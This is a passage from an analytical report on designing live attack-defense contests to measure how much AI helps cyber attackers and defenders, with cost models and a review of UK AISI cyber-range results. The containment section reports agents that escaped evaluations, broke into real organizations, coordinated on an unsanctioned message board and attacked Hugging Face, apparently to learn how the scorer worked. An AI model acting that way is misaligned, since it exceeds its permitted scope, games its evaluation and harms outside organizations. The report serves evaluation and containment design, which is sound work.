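probability that team *i* beats team *j* = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

To measure uplift, the analyst multiplies a team's strength by an unknown factor *u* whenever the team has AI, then finds the strengths and the value of *u* that best fit all the results. If *u* is 2.33, AI raises a team's chance of beating an equally strong rival without AI from 50% to 70%. The same factor would raise an 80% chance to 90% and a 20% chance to 37%. One number can therefore describe AI's effect even when the teams are badly matched.

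That single number depends on strong assumptions. The basic model has no draws, so a contest with many of them needs an extended version. The model also assumes that AI multiplies every team's strength by the same amount and that strength lies on a single scale. But a team that is excellent at web services and poor at compiled programs may beat a rival that usually beats stronger teams. Analysts can rate each team's attack and defense separately, which fits the question of uplift better but requires more data. Only matches in which exactly one team has AI provide direct evidence about *u*, though the others help to rate the teams.

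Recording results for each service separately is another improvement that takes little extra work. Suppose a match has five services whose results have a correlation of 0.3 with one another. Those five results carry about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. If the outcome is the average over the five services, and each service's result is as noisy as that of a whole match with one machine, about 22 matches would give the precision that otherwise takes 49. One spectacular win would also distort the average less.

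### Keeping agents inside the game

In a live contest, AI agents are told to attack other people's machines, so the organizers must make sure they attack only the intended ones. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into real organizations during cyber evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the Anthropic cases to misconfigured evaluations.

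The OpenAI case is particularly relevant to contests with many agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. In an attack-defense game, the scorer is the gameserver, which every team has to contact to submit flags.

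Instructions alone are not enough to contain an agent. Prompts in a UK AI Security Institute test asked models to imagine they were security experts in a capture-the-flag contest. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the AI's behavior was "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but broke no explicit prohibition. Contest organizers should state the prohibitions so everyone knows what counts as a violation, then build the network to prevent agents from breaking them.

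The game network should have no route to the internet except a monitored connection to the AI provider. The organizers should supply the players' computers, because a laptop that is also connected to a home network or a phone's hotspot could give an agent a way out. They should also provide local copies of the software that players normally download. Web search is harder to replace. Removing it closes a possible way out but also weakens the AI, so the trial would measure something slightly different from ordinary use.

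A containment failure, in which an agent leaves the network, would also force the organizers to stop the game, and every team in it would lose its result. The organizers should budget for a rehearsal in which agents or specialists try to get out, and for a few replacement games.

### A cost model

The cost of a trial has two parts. The organizers pay once for services, checkers and isolation, and then pay for players, staff and AI in every match:

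total cost = fixed cost + number of matches × cost per match

These items have no official prices, so the example below relies mostly on assumptions. It assumes a four-hour session between two teams of four, one of which has AI. The AI cost figure comes from the 15-minute matches between AI teams.

| Item | Basis | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Assumed: 8 people × 4 hours × $50 | $1,600 |
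| Staff | Assumed: 2 people × 4 hours × $75 | $600 |
| AI for one team | 16 quarter-hours × $4.50 | $72 |
| Total | | $2,272 |

The fixed cost would be $120,000, assuming $80,000 for ten services (80 hours each to build and test, at $100 an hour) and $40,000 for isolation and rehearsals.

| Matches | Total cost | Average cost per match |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | $231,000 | $4,700 |
| 98 | $343,000 | $3,500 |
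| 196 | $565,000 | $2,900 |

Precision, defined as one divided by the variance of an estimate, grows in proportion to the number of matches, so the last column also shows how the cost of precision falls as a trial grows. A small live trial is poor value because its organizers pay for all the services but use them only a few times.

Preparing for a match could cost more than playing it. If every player spends ten paid hours beforehand writing tools and studying the services, each match costs another $4,000, nearly tripling the total. Trials in other fields have required far more time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial of AI help that ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. At $50 an hour, paying one participant to attend every session would cost $7,800.

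Attackers can be expensive too. A professional red team of four, at an assumed $100 an hour each, would add $1,600 for each four-hour attack on a network. AI agents would be much cheaper opponents, but the contest would then measure performance against those agents rather than against people.

AI costs little in the example, but the amount depends on how heavily teams use it. In the 23 matches, the cost per team ranged from $1.39 to $11.87. In the final round of DARPA's contest, the seven teams spent $82,000 on language models, according to Carney, or about $11,700 each. If a treated team spent that much in one match, AI would cost about five times as much as the players and staff together. The organizers should set a spending limit and report it, since $100 of AI and $10,000 of AI are different treatments.

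DARPA's contest was expensive even though each result was cheap. The finalists spent $359,000 on computing and AI in the final, or about $152 for each successful task. That figure leaves out prizes and the cost of developing the systems. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the top three prizes at $8.5 million in total and reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in AI credits for development. A trial does not need prizes that large, but $152 per task would be a misleading guide to its budget.

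Recruitment adds to the cost. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for which researchers invited over 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and the researchers ended up with 527 usable teams, or one for every 13 invitations. At that rate, finding the 196 teams needed for 98 matches, with each team playing once, would take about 2,600 invitations. People who can play an attack-defense game may be harder to find.

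Some teams that sign up will not play. At NeuroGrid, 1,337 human-only teams registered but only 958 attempted a challenge, according to Help Net Security. A puzzle contest can go on without the missing teams, but in a two-team match one absence wastes the other team's session. At NeuroGrid's no-show rate of 28%, both teams would be present in only about half of the scheduled matches. Paid players would presumably be more reliable, but organizers should still have substitutes ready.

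A match between AI agents costs $9 in model fees for both teams, so about 250 of them cost as much as one match between human teams. Organizers could use AI matches beforehand to find broken checkers, unbalanced sides and machines on which nobody scores, but not to find out how much human teams vary.

### Comparison with a puzzle-style trial

A fair cost comparison requires both trials to be equally precise. Suppose AI raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations in either format. A puzzle-style trial then needs about 98 people with AI and 98 without, or 196 in total, which is somewhat more than the 157 in the RAND trial. A live trial in which every team plays once needs about 98 matches, assuming the two teams' scores in a match are otherwise unrelated.

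At the same rates of pay, and with the eight hours that RAND's participants had, the 196 puzzle players would cost $78,400. Adding an assumed $12,000 for staff, $2,000 for AI and $34,000 for three attack chains and the machines to run them on brings the total to about $126,000, compared with $343,000 for the live trial. On these assumptions, the same precision costs about 2.7 times as much in the live contest. This fits Sperisen and colleagues' warning about the cost of active defenders, though they give no figures.

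Much of the cost difference comes from using teams of four, because 98 matches would then require 784 people. If players competed one against one, the live trial would cost about $225,000, or 1.8 times as much as the puzzle-style trial. Crossover matches and skill tests could lower the cost further, but a puzzle-style trial could use similar methods. Paying for preparation would widen the cost gap again.

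The ratio also assumes that AI has the same effect, relative to the noise, in both formats. If agents can solve the puzzles by themselves, a small puzzle-style trial will detect the difference easily. If AI's effect against live opponents were only half as large relative to the noise, the live trial would need four times as many matches, or about 392, and would cost roughly $1 million.

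## What live opposition shows about AI assistance and what it leaves out

Under the previous section's assumptions, a live trial costs about 2.7 times as much as an equally precise puzzle-style trial. The extra cost is justified only if live opponents test abilities that fixed puzzles cannot. The table lists six such abilities. For each, it gives an outcome that experimenters could count and the logs they would need.

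| Ability | Observable outcome | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing a patch | Share of vulnerable rivals that a team exploits before they patch | Flag submissions and patch times |
| Repairing without breaking a service | Known attacks that fail while the service still passes its checks | Organizers' test attacks and checker results |
| Keeping access after discovery | Time from an eviction to renewed control | Ownership log on a separate scoring server |
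| Adapting an exploit to a changed target | Share of altered services that the attacker still breaks into | Network recordings, service versions and flag submissions |
| Dividing effort between attack and defense | Flags lost through a flaw that the team was already exploiting elsewhere | Flags stolen and lost, sorted by flaw |
| Resisting deception aimed at the AI | Harmful actions after a planted false message | The AI's transcripts and command logs |

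A live opponent can turn a small gain in speed into a successful attack or hide the gain. Suppose an attacker needs 40 minutes to exploit a flaw and the defender patches it after 30. The attack succeeds if AI cuts the attacker's time to 25 minutes, but it still fails if AI cuts the time only to 32, and the match result then doesn't reflect the eight minutes saved. Timing attackers on a private copy of the target, as suggested for king-of-the-hill games, would reveal that gain.

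Testing a repair requires checking that the service still works, as well as attacking it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks with and without AI defenders. In an hour without opposition, the attacker took all 6 flags on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. When a defending agent controlled every machine, the attacker took none. But on the larger network, the defenders had blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. The researchers report this as complete prevention, although on a company's network it would also be an outage for customers.

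A defender on one database server also received a 33% success rate, even though the attacker took 20 flags, the same number as with no defender. The 33% comes entirely from the ten flags the attacker would not have captured anyway.

A defender can detect an intruder quickly and still fail to remove it. In another of these experiments, alias2-mini, a smaller model, noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6. But it failed to replace the network's passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. With Claude defending, the number of compromised machines fell by 45%. An evaluator who measured only time to detection would have preferred the worse defender. Scoring how well a defender holds and retakes machines, as king-of-the-hill games do, avoids this mistake.

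Agents can sometimes adapt an attack when a defense blocks it. In *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote their attacks to get past defensive software on the target. To test this ability in people, the organizers could give everyone the same working exploit and then change the target so that the exploit fails, for example by making the web shop's search box reject quotation marks. Testing only players who had found the exploit themselves would make the groups hard to compare, because AI may affect who finds it.

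If a team steals flags through a flaw and then loses flags through the same flaw in its own service, it has probably neglected its defense, since it already knew about the flaw. But it may have left the service unpatched on purpose to avoid revealing the flaw to its rivals, so analysts should read the team's messages before calling this a mistake.

Agents can also fall for tricks. In tests by Liu and colleagues, they sometimes set off honeypots, decoys that exist only to reveal intruders. To test AI-assisted defenders, organizers could plant a log entry claiming that the backup program is malicious on a random half of the networks, and a harmless entry on the other half. The difference in harmful actions between the two halves would measure the effect of the deception. There was no such comparison for the self-inflicted shutdown at the 2026 Western regional.

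### Do tests without defenders overstate the risk?

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limitations of capture-the-flag tests. Critics can build on this to argue that such tests exaggerate how much AI helps criminals. The argument has four premises:

1. The tests measure attacks on systems that nobody is defending.
2. Real attackers face people and software that notice intrusions and respond.
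3. These defenses stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed.
4. They lower the success rate of attackers with AI by more percentage points than that of attackers without it.

If all four premises are true, uplift against real targets is smaller than uplift in the tests. RAND's participants did attack passive machines, many organizations do monitor their networks, and the matches with AI defenders show that opposition can stop a capable attacker. The last premise is the least certain. It matters because uplift is the difference between two success rates, and defenders may lower one more than the other. The table shows hypothetical examples.

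| What the defenders stop | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Half of all attacks | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 50% of attacks without AI, 80% with AI | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| 90% of attacks without AI, 25% with AI | 2% | 45% | 43 points |

Defenders might stop a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of unassisted ones if AI makes attackers easier to notice, and there is some evidence that it does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Liu and colleagues also found that agents left warning signals on networks with active defenses. But if AI lets attackers finish before anyone responds, defenders might mostly stop the slower attackers without AI, and a test without defenders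 would then understate uplift. No published trial has measured how often defenders stop attacks both with and without AI, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

The opposing argument is that many real targets are barely defended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He advises organizations to patch within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Contest players expect an attack and may patch within minutes, so a contest may understate what AI would add to an attack on a company that takes a week to patch.

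Tests without defenders and contests with alert defenders can both be accurate, but for different victims. Suppose attackers try once to break into each of 100 organizations. AI raises the success rate by 40 percentage points at the 80 poorly defended ones and by 2 points at the 20 well-defended ones. It then causes 32 extra break-ins in the first group and 0.4 in the second, for a total of 32.4. Applying the result of a test without defenders to all 100 organizations would give an estimate of 40, which is fairly close, while applying the contest result would give only 2.

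The answer changes if a break-in at a well-defended organization, such as a power company, does 100 times as much harm as others. AI then adds 32 + 40 = 72 units of harm. The test without defenders would predict 832 units, nearly twelve times as many, and the contest would predict about 42. A test without defenders is therefore a better guide to crimes against whoever is easiest to attack, and a contest is a better guide to attacks on well-guarded targets. Estimating overall risk requires measuring uplift against absent, slow and alert defenders, and knowing how common each is and how much harm a break-in does.

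### The UK institute's test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simulated networks known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two, which involve a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that the corporate attack, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert 20 hours.

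In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These agents started with access to the network, so the results don't measure whether they could break in.

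In its April report, AISI wrote that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. In July, AISI still listed the same omissions.

Its newest range, Zero Energy, is harder. It has stronger security controls, including endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine), and its builders did not plant a route to the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra still completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not interrupted by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

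These results show that the best models can now succeed without planted weaknesses, but not that they could beat a security team. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy had no person or AI responding to intrusions. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI plans to fix the error and test starting positions inside and outside the network.

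The running times give a rough idea of how much difference a security team might make. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a run of that length started at 6 p.m. would have finished at about 9:30 the next morning. A team that expelled the intruder overnight would have stopped it, but one that first checked its alerts that morning might have been too late. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, perhaps for the fastest run. The models also had no reason to hide, and a defender might have made them slower or more careful.

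Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. All the runs were also against the same network, so they cannot show how often the models would succeed elsewhere. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' capabilities. That may well be right, since larger budgets or human guidance could improve performance on Zero Energy, but the models could still succeed less often against defended companies.

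In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh makes a similar distinction. He sees no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### How closely the games resemble real attacks

Adding defenders removes one difference between tests and real attacks, but others remain. Organizers can reduce some of them, and can roughly estimate the price using the cost assumptions from the previous section.

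Players know that the services contain flaws, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system and find nothing. To reproduce that uncertainty, organizers can add services with no known flaws and tell players that some may be secure. Adding five at $8,000 each would raise the trial's fixed cost by $40,000, or a third, and most of them would produce few results. Organizers could instead use ordinary commercial software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using commercial software saves the cost of inventing flaws, but any flaws that players find are real, and the organizers would have to report them to the manufacturers.

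In attack-defense games, attackers and defenders have the same code. This is realistic for open-source software but not for a company's internal programs. Organizers can instead have one team attack and the other defend, and give the attackers only a network address. However, each two-team match then produces one attack to study instead of two, so the trial needs twice as many matches.

Attackers often face no penalty for noise, because stolen flags count even if the theft sets off every alarm. Organizers could deduct points for alarms, but players would then learn to avoid those particular alarms. A better method is to pay someone to watch the network and respond. At $75 an hour, one analyst would add $300, or about 13%, to the cost of a four-hour match. As with a shared red team, the same analysts should cover treated and control teams equally.

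Matches are short, but real intruders can wait weeks for a defender to make a mistake. Extending a match from 4 hours to 40 would raise its cost from about $2,300 to $22,700, and 49 of the longer matches would cost $1.1 million before fixed costs. Long runs are much cheaper with agents. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168.

Finally, players face no legal risk. Organizers could reduce the pay of attackers whom defenders identify, but that is a poor substitute for the threat of prison. The lack of legal risk may not matter much for estimating whether a determined criminal would succeed, but it matters more for estimating how many people would try, which a contest cannot measure.

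Realistic networks take a long time to build and can become too easy almost immediately. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. New ranges also bring safety problems. In August 2026, AISI published an incident report on agents that had acted outside the intended test during an exercise comparing a new range with an existing one.

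### Three policy questions

Policymakers may want to know whether AI makes novices dangerous, whether it makes experts faster, and whether defenders gain as much as attackers. Answering these questions requires measuring different outcomes, usually with different participants.

For novices, the most useful outcome to measure is the share who gain full control of a network within a fixed time, both with no defenders and with slow ones. Suppose no novice succeeds without AI and 5% succeed with it. An average score might barely change, because 95% still fail, but if thousands of people tried, a 5% success rate would be a serious concern.

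Experts may already succeed at nearly every attack, so their success rate has little room to rise. Experimenters should measure the time and human attention that each successful attack takes. If AI cuts an expert's working time per attack from ten hours to two, the expert can attack five times as many targets in a week with no change in success rate.

To compare attackers and defenders, experimenters need to measure availability as well as break-in rates in the two-by-two design. Outside a contest, the need to keep systems running may limit how much defenders gain from AI. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports the NCSC's view that defenders cannot use agents as freely as attackers do, because the defenders risk breaking things. But some defensive work carries little risk. In two weeks of testing its own systems, AISI used AI models to search a staging version, a separate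 copy for testing changes. The search found several real problems, including a setting that let malicious users impersonate others, and AISI then fixed the problems.

The risk of a break-in also depends on the number of attacks. Anthropic cites the truism that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders need to succeed every time. Suppose a company faces four independent attacks a month, each with a 5% chance of success. Its chance of at least one break-in that month is 18.5%. If both sides adopt AI, the chance per attack might fall to 2.5% while the number of attacks rises to ten. The monthly risk would then rise to 22.4%, even though defenders had become better at stopping each attack. A contest can estimate the success rate per attack, but the number of attacks has to come from other sources.

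A combined score is not enough to answer any of these questions because very different kinds of help can add the same number of points, as in the king-of-the-hill example. A tool that added 100 points for attack and lost 100 through bad repairs would appear to have no effect.

### When agents play largely alone

Human uplift was easier to interpret when people did most of the work and asked an AI for advice. RAND's agent re-test suggests that a person may now add very little to an agent's work.

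A trial with an agent-only group can show how much the people contribute, because it measures the agent alone (A) as well as people alone (H) and people with AI (HA). The table gives three sets of invented success rates.

| H | HA | A | Uplift (HA − H) | What people add to the agent (HA − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 50 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 50 points | 40 points |
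| 10% | 30% | 60% | 20 points | −30 points |

The first two cases have the same uplift but different implications. If people add nothing, almost anyone who can start the agent may be able to carry out the attack, but if they add 40 points, their skill still matters. In the last case, people hold the agent back. If they learned to leave it alone, uplift could rise by 30 points without a better model.

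The campus contest, where the best agent outscored most human teams, may have been close to the last case. Tang and colleagues found that advanced agents needed only about a fifth of the cumulative running time, and that some challenges were hard only for people and others only for agents. An agent-only pilot could therefore help organizers choose services where human skill still makes a difference.

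Agent-only teams should have the same model, tools, time and spending limit as the teams of people with AI. The experimenter should fix the agents' instructions in advance and log every human intervention, even telling a paused attacker to continue, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues sometimes had to do in the matches with AI defenders. The organizers should randomly choose which places in the schedule go to agent-only teams, so that both kinds of team face similar opponents. Under the earlier cost assumptions, an agent-only team costs $72 per match, compared with $872 for four people with AI, although human opponents still need to be paid.

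Human uplift remains a useful measure if it counts everything a person can do with AI, not just the success rate of each attack. Suppose an unaided attacker tries one target a day and succeeds 30% of the time. With AI, the same person supervises 20 attacks a day, each with the same 30% chance. AI doesn't raise the success rate, but it raises the expected number of break-ins from 0.3 to 6 a day. An experimenter can measure this by giving each participant several targets and recording the number of successes and the hours of human attention.

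Agent-only matches would also help keep a trial's results up to date, because organizers could repeat them whenever a new model appeared without recruiting another control group. The difference A − H would then estimate uplift for someone who leaves everything to the agent. It would be too low for skilled users who improve the agent's work and too high for users who make it worse.
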